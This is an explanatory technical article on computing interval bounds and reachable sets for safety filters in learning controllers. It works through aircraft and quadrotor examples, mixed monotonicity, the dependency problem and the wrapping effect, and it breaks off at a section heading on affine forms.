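# Interval bounds and probabilistic models of uncertainty in safe learning controllers, and what they cost to compute

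## What a safe learning controller has to predict

A controller is a program that reads a machine's condition many times a second and sends commands to its motors, valves or control surfaces. A learning controller starts without a good rule for choosing these commands and finds one by trying actions and observing the results. Safe learning control is the branch of engineering that tries to keep those trials from wrecking the machine or hurting anyone. It draws on control theory, which supplies models and proofs, and on reinforcement learning, which is machine learning by trial and error. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) counts over a thousand publications on safe reinforcement learning, up from tens a few years earlier.

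Methods that offer more than good average behaviour generally compute where an action could take the machine before the controller acts. A single predicted outcome is not enough, because the model behind it is uncertain. One approach gives every uncertain quantity an interval with a lower and an upper bound, and computes with those bounds. The other learns a probabilistic model from data, often a Gaussian process (which gives a mean and a variance for an unknown function at every input), and allows a small, stated chance of error. Either way, the computation has to finish before the next decision is due, so speed matters as much as accuracy.

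### An aircraft that learns to use its elevator

*A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments* (Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated task from Delft University of Technology in which an aircraft flies at a constant 300 feet per second. The controller can move only the elevator, the hinged surface at the tail that pitches the nose up or down. It must keep the aircraft within 80 feet of its starting altitude and keep the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, between −15° and 12°. Outside that range, the task counts the aircraft as stalled.

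The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the aircraft at one moment: altitude *h*, pitch angle *θ*, angle of attack *α* and pitch rate *q*, all measured as deviations from level flight. The *action* is one of four elevator deflections *δ* (−4°, −2°, 2° or 4°), and the controller chooses again every 0.1 seconds. The *dynamics* are the rule by which state and action determine what happens next. Here they are four equations for the rates of change:

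- altitude: *ḣ* = 300(*θ* − *α*)
- pitch angle: *θ̇* = *q*
- angle of attack: *α̇* = −0.64*α* + 0.938*q* − 0.0014*δ*
- pitch rate: *q̇* = −1.568*α* − 0.879*q* − 0.1137*δ*

The elevator acts almost entirely through the last equation. It changes the pitch rate, which changes the angle of attack, which bends the flight path and finally changes the altitude, the quantity the controller has to hold.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. In reinforcement learning, the learner receives a number after each action, called the reward, and adjusts its policy to maximize the sum of future rewards, usually giving later rewards less weight. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Nunes, 2019) suggests training a controller to hold altitude with a penalty that grows with the distance from the target. The method is appealing because the designer doesn't have to specify how an aircraft flies.

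A learner has to try an unfamiliar action to find out whether it is better, and this exploration can be dangerous. A common scheme picks a random action with some probability. If that probability starts at 0.2 and the controller makes ten decisions a second, it makes two random elevator movements per second on average. Purely random commands end the simulated flight after an average of six seconds. García and Fernández (2014) warned in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* that trial and error can damage the learning system itself, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) adds that an agent can get trapped in states it cannot leave.

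### Why a penalty for crashing does not prevent crashes

The obvious remedy is to penalize failure very heavily. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that for deterministic systems, under mild assumptions, some finite penalty makes the optimal controller avoid failure wherever failure is avoidable, and that larger penalties also work.

But their theorem describes the controller at the end of the optimisation, and they set aside how to learn safely. A learner without a model finds out about a penalty by incurring it. If it explores randomly, it also keeps choosing penalised actions until someone turns the exploration off. Nunes points out that averaging causes a further problem. A learner estimates the value of an action from many outcomes, and if only a few of them were disasters, the estimate may look less alarming than the designer intended. An occasional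 failure may be tolerable in Nunes's example of a robot waiter that drops plates, but it clearly isn't in an airliner.

A penalty also doesn't guarantee how safe the finished policy will be. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained policies with low and high penalties on a simple wheeled vehicle and a quadrotor, both simulated, and tested each policy over 10,000 episodes. With the low penalty, the vehicle stayed safe in 1.8% of episodes and the quadrotor in 47.3%. With the high penalty, those rates rose to 100% and 99.9%, but the vehicle's sideways tracking error roughly doubled, from 0.53 to 1.11 metres. The tests were hard because the path to follow was designed to run outside the safe region. But an engineer can find out which penalty is large enough only by testing, and testing doesn't prove that the policy is safe.

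Training the policy in a simulator helps avoid real crashes, but the simulator is itself a model of the aircraft, and differences between the two will affect how the policy performs in flight. To rule out an action before anyone has tried it, the controller needs a prediction of the action's effect and a measure of how wrong that prediction can be.

### Fatal states, and states that lead to them

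A *fatal state* is one that counts as failure. In the elevator task that means leaving the altitude band or stalling; Mannucci and colleagues also count running out of fuel and injuring a bystander. Checking only that the next state is not fatal is not enough, because failure may already be unavoidable. Suppose the aircraft has broken no limit yet but is 75 feet below its starting altitude, descending steadily at 4°. It is losing about 21 feet a second, so it will reach the altitude limit in a little under a quarter of a second. Full nose-up elevator starts to raise the pitch rate at once, but the flight path hardly changes in that time, so it is too late to keep the aircraft inside the band.

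Mannucci and colleagues call such states lead-to-fatal. Massiani and colleagues describe the complement, the *viability kernel*, which contains every state from which some controller can avoid failure forever. In principle, an engineer could compute the lead-to-fatal states in advance by working backwards from failure. Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023) explain in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* that the popular method lays a grid over the state space, so the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 25 divisions per variable has 390,625 cells for the four-variable aircraft and would have about 95 trillion for ten variables.

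Most practical schemes therefore check only whether one particular escape still works from the state the action leads to. This escape is called a *backup*, and it is a sequence of actions or a policy that returns the system to states known to be safe. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) give two conditions for a backup policy. It must keep the system inside a certain safe set once the system is there, and from a surrounding region it must bring the system into that set within a fixed time without entering a failure state on the way.

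Fighter jets already carry an automatic ground collision avoidance system, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). It predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain, and if it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. A *safety filter* is a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it when the predicted outcomes are unsafe. The proposals can come from any source, so a learning controller can take the pilot's place. Singletary and colleagues flew a version that blends the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre on a modified F-16. In fourteen test scenarios, it kept the aircraft within the limits even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

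### Predicting a set of states

With an uncertain model, the filter has to predict all the places the aircraft could be after an action. This prediction is a *reachable set*, which contains every state the system can be in at a given time, over all allowed values of the uncertain quantities. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard) also includes every possible starting state, which matters when sensors can't determine the current state exactly.

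For most systems nobody can compute the reachable set exactly, as *TIRA* (2019), which presents a software toolbox for interval reachability, acknowledges. The substitute is an *over-approximation*, a set that is easier to compute and certain to contain the reachable set. The simplest is a *box*, given by one interval for each state variable. An approximation that might miss part of the reachable set can't establish safety, because the missed states might include one where the aircraft hits the ground. The check also has to cover the time between decisions, since an aircraft can leave its altitude band and return within a tenth of a second.

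A *bounding model* returns such a set of possible next states instead of a single predicted state. Feeding each set back into the model gives a prediction several steps ahead, but the sets tend to grow with each step. This growth causes *conservatism*, which means that the filter rejects some safe actions because their enlarged sets include a fatal state. An extremely conservative filter prevents failures but also keeps the learner from learning anything.

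### Where the uncertainty comes from

Brunke and colleagues write the dynamics as *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ, *w*ₖ), where *x* is the state, *u* the action and *w* a random disturbance at step *k*. They split *f* into a part the engineer knows beforehand and a part that must be learned from data. Such a model can be wrong in three ways, and data affects them differently.

A parameter may be fixed but unknown. In the elevator task, the elevator is up to 5% stronger or weaker than its nominal value, and its strength stays the same for a whole flight. The controller can estimate such a parameter well from data. If the measurement errors are independent, four times as many measurements halve the error of the estimate, provided the controller moves the elevator enough to reveal its effect. The prediction should also treat the parameter as a constant. A model that lets elevator strength change within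 these limits at every step still gives a valid set, but the set includes flights that no real aircraft could make.

A disturbance, such as a gust of wind, takes a new value at every step. The engineer can learn from more data how strong gusts get and how often they occur, but the data don't reduce the gusts themselves, so learning can't shrink the predicted set below a minimum size.

The form of the model may also be wrong. The four equations above are linear, so doubling the angle of attack doubles its effect, which is not true of a real wing near stall. Fitting the coefficients to more flight data makes them more precise but does not correct the form of the equations. A flexible model such as a Gaussian process can reduce this error, though mainly near its data. A controller that explores cautiously collects little data near the fatal states, where an error in the model would do the most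 harm.

### Two kinds of guarantee

A *worst-case guarantee* holds for every value within the assumed bounds. To use one, the engineer has to know the bounds, for example that the elevator loses at most 5% of its effect or that no gust exceeds a certain speed. The engineer doesn't need to know how likely each value is. If ice on the tail reduces the elevator's effect by 8%, the guarantee no longer holds. Wide bounds protect against this but make the controller conservative, and Brunke and colleagues remark that designing for the worst case usually gives poor performance.

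A *probabilistic guarantee* holds with at least a stated probability, under assumptions about the data or the unknown function. The engineer doesn't need hard limits on every quantity, but does need to know other things, such as how the noise is distributed, how quickly the unknown part of the dynamics can vary, or whether future flights will resemble the recorded ones. Whether these are easier to know than bounds depends on the machine. I expect the bounds to be easier for a well-documented actuator, but probably neither is easy for airflow around a damaged wing.

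The engineer also has to specify whether the stated probability applies to a single time step or a whole flight. Brunke and colleagues define it for each constraint at each time step. If a controller makes 600 decisions in a minute, each safe with probability 99.9%, and the errors are independent, it has only about a 55% chance of getting through that minute without a violation. To promise 99% for the whole minute without assuming independence, the engineer has to hold the chance of error at each decision to about 1 in 60,000.

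Penalties give neither kind of guarantee; Brunke and colleagues classify them as only encouraging safety. Terminology varies between papers. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) calls only methods with hard guarantees "provably safe" and calls the rest "safe", while Nunes uses "δ-safe" for a method whose actions are safe with probability 1 − δ.

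### Three measures for comparing methods

*Validity of the guarantee* is the first thing to check, because a small set computed quickly is not useful if the aircraft is regularly outside it. The guarantee is valid if the true outcome falls inside the predicted set as often as claimed and the assumptions behind that claim hold on the actual machine.

*Conservatism* can be measured by the size of the predicted set, or more directly by needless interventions. Kim and colleagues compare filters by the states in which each one leaves the original command unchanged. A filter with more such states interferes less. This comparison also reflects a loss that set size misses, since a filter can reject a safe action only because its one backup manoeuvre would not work afterwards.

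Computing time should be judged against the control period, the time between decisions. The elevator controller has 100 milliseconds. If it holds each of its four deflections constant, it has four predictions to make and up to 25 milliseconds for each. If it checks every sequence of five deflections, it has 1,024 predictions to make and less than a tenth of a millisecond for each. The safe policies of Yun and colleagues need 0.34 to 0.82 milliseconds per decision on a data-centre graphics processor, but their method assumes exactly known dynamics and so has no uncertainty to propagate. Training the policies beforehand took hours, up to about 14 for the quadrotor. Work done before the flight doesn't count against the control period unless the controller has to repeat it whenever new data change the model.

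## Stating uncertainty as intervals and propagating them

To get a worst-case guarantee, an engineer must first specify every bound numerically. A computer then carries the bounds through the equations, a step that has been proven to work. If the aircraft ends up outside the predicted box, one of the bounds was probably wrong.

### Where the bounds come from

Tolerances are the easiest bounds to find. A manufacturer states how far a part may deviate from its nominal value, and the engineer copies the figure into the model. In the elevator task, the 5% tolerance turns the coefficient −0.1137 into the interval [−0.1194, −0.1080]. Published tolerances are usually based on tests of many parts, which is a good reason to trust them. But they usually describe an intact part under normal conditions, whereas Mannucci and colleagues use their 5% to represent a small malfunction or a deteriorated control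 surface. No data sheet covers that, so the 5% is an assumption about how bad the damage could be.

Physical limits also give bounds. An elevator can't move past its mechanical stops, and a motor can't deliver more power than its battery supplies. These limits need no data, but they tend to be much wider than the range the machine uses in practice. Some limits that look physical are the engineer's own choice. For a simulated quadrotor, Mannucci and colleagues restrict the speed to 1.2 metres per second in either direction, because their method needs a finite range. The quadrotor can physically go faster, so they have to count exceeding the limit as a failure.

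Without a data sheet, the engineer can fit a model to recorded flights and use the largest residual, or difference between the model's prediction and what happened, as the bound. This bound covers errors that nobody thought of, including errors in the form of the model, but later errors can exceed it. Suppose the engineer has 1,000 residuals and the controller makes 600 decisions in the next minute. Even if all the errors are independent and follow the same distribution, the largest of the 1,600 is equally likely to be any one of them, so there is a 37.5% chance that it occurs in the new flight and exceeds the bound.

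Recorded data can also bound the parameters of a model. Leurent, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, describe building the set of possible parameters from the confidence region of a statistical fit. A worst-case calculation over a 95% confidence region gives a guarantee with at most 95% confidence.

A *Lipschitz constant* limits how fast a function can change. Suppose an unknown drag force changes by at most 2 newtons for each metre per second of speed, and a test at 10 metres per second measured 30 newtons. At 13 metres per second, the force must lie between 24 and 36 newtons. One measurement gives an interval at every other speed, but the interval widens with distance from the measured speed, so tight bounds require closely spaced tests. Ten test values for each of ten state variables would require ten billion tests. In *Learning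 Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) avoid this by computing interval bounds over a whole region of the state space at once. They trained and certified a controller for a ten-state quadrotor model in under ten minutes, not counting compilation.

If an engineer uses the steepest slope in the data as the Lipschitz constant, it may be too low, because the function may be steeper between the data points. *TIRA* includes a more careful method of this kind for estimating how strongly the outcome depends on the starting state. It samples some slopes, then runs an optimiser to search for points where the slope falls outside the estimated bounds. This gives much better estimates than *TIRA*'s rigorous alternative, but no formal guarantee, because the search may miss the worst point.

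Intervals estimated from data tend to be too narrow, and the engineer may not notice until the machine leaves the predicted range. Intervals based on physical limits tend to be too wide, which is easier to notice because the controller rejects too many actions.

The current state also needs bounds. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) starts each prediction from a box around the estimated state to allow for sensing errors, modelling errors and disturbances.

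### Computing with intervals

The mathematician Ramon Moore developed interval arithmetic. According to the obituary *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)*, he conceived of interval analysis in 1958, the year he joined Lockheed's research laboratories in Palo Alto. Reliable Computing's *Ramon E. Moore* lists his 1962 Stanford dissertation on automatic error analysis in digital computing. His book *Interval Analysis* followed in 1966. Moore (1968), in *Practical Aspects of Interval Computation*, also covered systems of differential equations, which a controller needs.

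For two intervals [*a*, *b*] and [*c*, *d*], the rules are:

- sum: [*a* + *c*, *b* + *d*]
- difference: [*a* − *d*, *b* − *c*]
- product: from the smallest to the largest of *ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd*
- quotient: [*a*, *b*] × [1/*d*, 1/*c*], provided that [*c*, *d*] does not contain zero

Subtraction pairs opposite ends because the smallest difference is the first interval's smallest value minus the second's largest. Multiplication involves four candidates because a negative factor reverses the order. For a 4° elevator deflection, the rule gives [−0.1194, −0.1080] × 4 = [−0.4776, −0.4320], so the elevator changes the pitch rate by between −0.4776 and −0.4320 degrees per second, every second. Similar rules for functions such as the cosine use the values at the two ends and at any peak or trough between them.

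Each rule returns an interval that contains every result the inputs could produce. When a program chains operations together, the interval from each step contains the true intermediate value, so the final interval is certain to contain the true range. This guarantee is called the *inclusion property*. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024) present *immrax*, software that applies it automatically by replacing each elementary operation in an ordinary program with its interval version.

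Interval arithmetic may give a range wider than the true one. For example, if *x*₁ and *x*₂ both lie between −0.1 and 0.1, it gives [−0.22, 0.22] for *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2*x*₁*x*₂, but the true range is [−0.18, 0.22]. The computed range is too wide because the rules let the two occurrences of each variable take different values.

A computer also has to round. To two decimal places, π/4 is 0.79 and π/3 is 1.05, but the interval [0.79, 1.05] misses the values between 0.7854 and 0.79. Moore's arithmetic therefore rounds outward, the lower bound down and the upper bound up, which gives [0.78, 1.05]. Not all control software does this. Harapanahalli and colleagues note that *immrax* does not bound rounding errors, and *TIRA* ignores the errors of its numerical integration. Rounding errors are tiny next to a 5% tolerance, so they probably matter little for control, but without outward rounding the result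 is not strictly a proof. Integration errors can be larger, depending on the time step.

### A quadrotor turning for a second and a half

The inclusion property also holds from one time step to the next. If the current box contains the true state, the next one does too.

Mannucci and colleagues' quadrotor flies in a square room ten metres across, and its controller chooses an action every half second. The controller has only bounds on the quadrotor's turn rate, which lies between π/4 and π/3 radians (45° and 60°) per second. After 1.5 seconds, the quadrotor has turned by 1.5 × [45°, 60°] = [67.5°, 90°].

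The heading *ψ* and the speed *V* determine how the position changes: *ẋ* = *V* cos *ψ* and *ẏ* = *V* sin *ψ*. Suppose the quadrotor starts at the centre of the room, flies along the *x*-axis at a constant 0.5 metres per second and turns towards the *y*-axis. It covers 0.25 metres in each half second. During the first, its heading lies somewhere between 0° and 30°, so *x* grows by between 0.25 × cos 30° and 0.25 × cos 0°, and *y* by between 0.25 × sin 0° and 0.25 × sin 30°. Repeating this twice more and rounding outward gives:

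| Time | Heading during the last half second | Heading at that time | *x* (metres) | *y* (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0° to 30° | 22.5° to 30° | 0.21 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 1.0 s | 22.5° to 60° | 45° to 60° | 0.34 to 0.49 | 0.09 to 0.35 |
| 1.5 s | 45° to 90° | 67.5° to 90° | 0.34 to 0.66 | 0.27 to 0.60 |

The walls are five metres from the centre, so this turn is clearly safe. But the final box is larger than it needs to be. The slowest turn ends at *x* = 0.588 and *y* = 0.393, the fastest at 0.477 for both, and every other constant turn rate ends between them. The smallest box containing all these endpoints is about a third as wide as the final box along *x* and a quarter as wide along *y*. The excess comes from the long time step, and shorter steps would reduce it. The calculation allows a quadrotor to fly at 90° for the whole last half second, although even the fastest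 turn reaches 90° only at the end.

An engineer could also simulate a few turns at different rates and take the extremes. Leurent and colleagues, following an earlier survey, call this a trajectory-based method and point out that it gives a subset of the true box. It can therefore miss the worst case unless the engineer knows in advance which trajectories are extreme.

### When two simulations are enough

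The engineer does know for *monotone* systems, where raising one state variable or input never lowers the rate of change of any other variable. For example, if one water tank drains into another, more water in the first tank or a stronger inflow can only make the second fill faster.

If a second run of such a system starts at least as high as the first in every variable and always receives at least as much input, it can never fall below the first. For that to happen, some variable in the second run would have to equal its value in the first and then drop below it. But when the two values are equal, all the other variables in the second run are still at least as high, so this variable's rate of change is at least as high as in the first run.

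For a monotone system, two simulations are enough, however many variables there are. One sets every starting value and input to its lower bound, and the other sets them all to their upper bounds. All other trajectories stay between these two. The resulting box is the smallest possible, because the system can reach both its lowest and highest corners. *TIRA* also covers systems that become monotone after the engineer reverses the sign of some variables, and it checks automatically whether such a reversal exists.

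An engineer may know that a system is monotone without knowing its equations. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) studies systems with unknown equations that an engineer can only run in a simulator, and notes that physical laws or geometry often justify assuming monotonicity. For example, it is usually easier to be sure that more inflow won't lower the level in a tank than to predict how much the level will rise.

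As long as the quadrotor's heading stays between 0° and 90°, a larger heading slows the growth of *x* and speeds up the growth of *y*, so reversing the sign of *x* makes the system monotone. The slowest and fastest turns then give the exact box.

The longest command in the task lasts 2.5 seconds, by which time the heading is between 112.5° and 150°. Beyond 90°, turning further slows the growth of *y*, and simulating the slowest and fastest turns no longer bounds the turns in between. The slowest turn ends at *y* = 0.880 metres and the fastest at 0.891, but a turn at about 53° per second ends at 0.906, which is only 1.5 centimetres outside that interval but enough to break the guarantee.

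### Doubling the system when it is not monotone

The aircraft in the elevator task fails the test. A higher pitch rate raises the angle of attack, and a higher angle of attack lowers the pitch rate. Reversing the sign of one or both variables cannot make both influences positive. This opposition also makes the aircraft stable in pitch, so an engineer would not want to remove it.

*Mixed monotonicity* handles such systems by separating the influences that raise a rate of change from those that lower it. For the lower bound of a variable, the engineer inserts the lower bounds of everything that raises it and the upper bounds of everything that lowers it. For the upper bound, the engineer does the opposite. With a minus sign for lower bounds, a plus sign for upper bounds and *E* for the effect of the elevator, the pitch-rate equation becomes two equations:

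- *q̇*₋ = −1.568*α*₊ − 0.879*q*₋ + *E*₋
- *q̇*₊ = −1.568*α*₋ − 0.879*q*₊ + *E*₊

The altitude equation splits in the same way, with *ḣ*₋ = 300(*θ*₋ − *α*₊) for the lower bound. The term −0.879*q*₋ is an exception to the rule. Its coefficient is negative, but the equation for the lower bound of *q* still uses *q*₋ rather than *q*₊, because in continuous time a trajectory can cross that bound only when its pitch rate equals *q*₋.

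The aircraft's four equations become eight, and one simulation of these gives lower and upper bounds on all four variables for every elevator strength within the tolerance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the general method, in which a single simulation with 2*n* variables gives a box of bounds for a system with *n* variables.

In discrete time, the engineer needs a *decomposition function* *h*(*x*, *y*) that increases with *x*, decreases with *y* and equals the original step function when *x* = *y*. For the step function *x*₁ − *x*₂, for example, *h*(*x*, *y*) = *x*₁ − *y*₂ works. *Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Büchi Specifications on Stochastic Systems* (2019) gives the rule that every state in the box [*a*, *b*] moves to a state in [*h*(*a*, *b*), *h*(*b*, *a*)]. The exception for a variable's effect on itself does not apply in discrete time, because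 a state can jump across a side of the box in one step.

In *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances*, Abate, Dutreix and Coogan (2020) proved that such a decomposition exists for every continuous-time system whose equations satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which includes nearly every system an engineer is likely to meet. They also showed how to construct the decomposition that gives the smallest boxes. Each lower side of the box moves at the lowest rate found anywhere on that side, and each upper side at the highest.

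One of their examples contains the equation *ẋ*₁ = |*x*₁ − *x*₂|, with *x*₁ starting between −1 and 1 and *x*₂ between 0 and 1. Over the whole box, the rate lies between 0 and 2. The lowest rate on the lower side, where *x*₁ = −1, is 1, and the highest rate on the upper side, where *x*₁ = 1, is also 1. At the start, both sides therefore move at the same speed and the interval for *x*₁ does not widen. If the bounds were computed from the range over the whole box instead, the interval would widen at a rate of 2.

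The construction can take a lot of computation, because it requires solving an optimisation problem at every moment of the simulation to find the lowest and highest rates. Sometimes the engineer can solve the problem in advance with a formula, but Abate and colleagues warn that the number of cases in the formula can grow exponentially with the number of variables. They suggest that a looser decomposition is sometimes better.

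*TIRA* uses a simpler method that needs only a lower and an upper bound on each slope, which is how much one variable changes the rate of another. If a slope lies between −1 and 5, the method treats the influence as positive, because most of the interval is positive. It then widens the bounds on the rate by 1 times the width of the variable's interval, to allow for slopes as low as −1.

Mixed-monotone boxes are valid but usually not exact, as *Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations* (2020) notes. For the aircraft, the intervals widen over time even though the real pitch oscillation dies away.

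These methods rely on numerical simulation, which introduces errors. Shen and Chou's method bounds these integration errors as well. Their software approximates the trajectory over a short time step with a polynomial and guesses an interval for the error. It then substitutes both into the integral form of the differential equation to compute a new error interval. If the new interval fits inside the guess, the guess was large enough, and the software can try to shrink it. Otherwise, it enlarges the guess and tries again. The resulting bound holds throughout the time step, not only at its end.

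### Why engineers choose intervals

Because a worst-case guarantee needs no probabilities, intervals suit quantities whose distribution nobody knows. The behaviour of other drivers is one example.

Leurent and colleagues tested this in a simulated roundabout. Their planner was given only the range of the parameters that describe how other drivers behave. It predicted boxes containing the possible states of the traffic and scored each plan by the worst outcome inside them. Over 100 runs, its worst score was 7.88, compared with 1.99 for a planner that picked one set of parameters at random and treated it as correct. Its mean score was also higher, at 10.73 compared with 9.95. A planner given the true parameters had a worst score of 9.83.

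Tolerances are also stated as intervals. Mannucci and colleagues call the interval form natural for models with uncertain parameters, and add that an engineer can always produce an interval by taking the lowest and highest possible outputs.

A box is easy to store and use. With *n* state variables it takes 2*n* numbers, so a ten-state quadrotor needs 20, while an ellipsoid for the same system needs 65, ten for its centre and 55 for its shape. The overlap of two boxes is another box, which *TIRA* lists as an advantage over more complicated sets. Checking a box against limits takes one comparison per limit, so the elevator task needs four, two for altitude and two for angle of attack.

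Plain interval arithmetic also takes little computation. An addition becomes two additions, and a multiplication becomes at most four multiplications and a few comparisons. Harapanahalli and colleagues say that an interval evaluation takes roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary one, or somewhat more. On a desktop computer, their software took an average of 48 microseconds to evaluate a small function with two inputs and two outputs, so about 2,000 such evaluations would fit into the elevator controller's 100 milliseconds. Using a simple integration method, the same software predicted the boxes for a vehicle steered by a neural network in 11 milliseconds.

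Computation time also grows moderately with the size of the system. On a 1.7 GHz laptop, *TIRA*'s mixed-monotone method took 0.05 seconds for a road network with three sections and 4.4 seconds for one with 99, about 90 times as long for 33 times as many variables. A grid over the state space would become infeasible with far fewer variables. At least in this Matlab implementation, computing a box for 99 variables is still too slow for a controller that decides ten times a second. For the aircraft's four variables, keeping the boxes small over many steps takes more computation than the basic calculation.

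## Why interval bounds grow, and the cost of keeping them tight

Interval boxes become larger than necessary when the calculation ignores a relation between quantities. For example, two terms in a formula may contain the same variable, or two state variables may always rise and fall together. Most remedies work by tracking some of these relations, and all of them take extra computation.

### The dependency problem

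Subtracting a quantity *x* between 0 and 1 from itself always gives zero, but the interval rule for subtraction gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. As in the earlier example with *x*₁ and *x*₂, the rules treat repeated occurrences of a variable as independent, which is called the *dependency problem*. If each variable appears only once, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of a continuous formula.

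Sometimes algebra removes the repetition. For *x* between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2] for *x*² + *x*, although the true range is [−0.25, 2]. The equivalent formula (*x* + ½)² − ¼ contains *x* only once and gives the exact range without extra computation. Many formulas cannot be rewritten this way, but even a partial rearrangement can help. In their work on certified neural network controllers, Harapanahalli and colleagues evaluate two formulas for the same quantity over the same inputs. The first gives [−5.75, 1.5], and the rearranged one gives [−5, 0]. Their proof requires that the quantity is never positive, so it succeeds only with the rearranged formula.

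In control, the repetition often comes from feedback. Suppose a state *x* lies between −1 and 1, and the controller corrects half of every deviation, so the next state is *x* + *u* with *u* = −0.5*x*. The true interval halves at every step. But if the program first bounds *u* by [−0.5, 0.5] and then adds it to *x*, it gets [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, the true interval is about a thousandth of the original width, while the computed one is about 58 times the original width. Backup policies usually use feedback, so this error can make the filter reject a backup that works.

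### The wrapping effect

Suppose a program rotates a square by 45° and then encloses it in the smallest upright box, which is √2 times as wide as the square. The next step rotates the whole box, including the corners outside the square, so the next box is twice as wide as the original square. After eight steps the square has made a full turn and is back where it started, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide. This example goes back to Moore. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang, 2026) works through it with a square 0.1 wide that ends in a box 1.6 wide.

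This is called the *wrapping effect*. Each box is already the smallest one around the rotated box before it, so better arithmetic within a step would not help. Shorter steps make the growth worse, although they would tighten the boxes for the turning quadrotor. A turn through an angle *θ* widens the box by a factor of cos *θ* + sin *θ*. For 1° steps this factor is only 1.017, but a full circle takes 360 steps and leaves the box about 480 times as wide as it was at the start.

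Neural networks have the same problem, with layers in place of time steps. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that interval bounds can grow exponentially with the number of layers even when the true range does not grow.

### A stable system with diverging bounds

*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) gives the example of a digital filter from signal processing. Each output is 1.8 times the previous output, minus 0.9 times the one before that, plus a term that depends on the input. With an input between 9.95 and 10.05, the output settles near 14, but the interval computed for it with interval arithmetic widens from 0.1 at the start to 117 after ten steps, about 320,000 after twenty and 10³³ after a hundred.

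The minus sign causes this, because the width of a difference is the sum of the two widths. Each new width is therefore 1.8 times the last one plus 0.9 times the one before, plus a constant. In the long run, the real filter multiplies the size of a deviation by about 0.95 per step, while the interval calculation multiplies the widths by about 2.2. An engineer can predict whether the widths will keep growing for any linear step by replacing every coefficient with its absolute value and checking whether the resulting system is stable.

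A similar check explains why the mixed-monotone boxes for the aircraft widen. In the equations for the widths, the coefficient −1.568, through which angle of attack affects pitch rate, becomes +1.568. The coefficients −0.64 and −0.879 keep their signs because each describes a variable's effect on itself. So the widths double about every 1.5 seconds, even though the real pitch oscillation halves about every 0.9 seconds. If the intervals for angle of attack and pitch rate both start 0.1 wide, the angle-of-attack interval is about 9° wide after ten seconds, a third of the range between the two stall limits, even without any uncertainty about the elevator.

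### Splitting the box

The simplest remedy is to cut the starting box into pieces, run the calculation on each piece and combine the results. If the program cuts [0, 1] into ten parts, *x* − *x* gives [−0.1, 0.1] on each, which is ten times tighter. But cutting each of *n* state variables' intervals into *k* parts makes *k*ⁿ boxes. With ten parts, that is 10,000 boxes for the four-variable aircraft and ten billion for a ten-variable quadrotor.

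Zhang's algorithm keeps cutting the starting box into smaller boxes until the result exceeds the true set by no more than a chosen tolerance *ε*. The number of smaller boxes is at most proportional to (2*w*e^*μ*/*ε*)ⁿ, where *w* is the width of the starting box, *n* is the number of variables, and e^*μ* limits how far neighbouring trajectories can spread apart. Halving the tolerance can therefore multiply the number of boxes by 16 for four variables and by 1,024 for ten.

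In one two-variable example, the true set is a thin parabola, which no single box can fit well even if the solver makes no errors. The algorithm covered it with 213 boxes at a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 boxes at 0.02. Making the tolerance 15 times finer multiplied the number of boxes by 218, close to 15² = 225.

The extra boxes may narrow the bounds very little. For a three-variable system, reducing the tolerance from 1 to 0.05 raised the computing time on a laptop from 0.16 to 36.8 seconds but narrowed the widest interval by only about 2%. Zhang also describes a variant that covers only the boundary of the set, which lowers the exponent from *n* to *n* − 1.

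### Centred forms

A *centred form* uses slopes to get a tighter range. The program evaluates the function at the middle of the box, then adds the interval of possible slopes multiplied by the distance from the middle. For example, when *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the true range of *x*(1 − *x*) is [0.24, 0.25], but plain interval arithmetic gives [0.16, 0.36]. The value at the middle is 0.25 and the slope, 1 − 2*x*, lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the centred form gives 0.25 + [−0.2, 0.2] × [−0.1, 0.1] = [0.23, 0.27].

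For narrow boxes, halving the width of the box halves the excess in plain interval arithmetic but quarters it in a centred form. Reducing the excess tenfold by splitting the box therefore takes ten parts per variable with plain intervals, but only about √10 with a centred form. For four variables, this means roughly 100 boxes instead of 10,000, and for ten variables, 100,000 instead of ten billion. The number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of variables, but more slowly.

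To use a centred form, the program has to bound the derivatives over the whole box, and *n* equations in *n* variables can have *n*² of them. Centred forms can also give wider bounds than plain interval arithmetic on wide boxes, where the slopes vary a lot. For *x*(1 − *x*) with *x* between −1 and 2, plain interval arithmetic gives an interval 6 wide, and the centred form gives one 9 wide. Both intervals are valid, so a program can compute both and keep the overlap.

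### Affine forms and zonotopes

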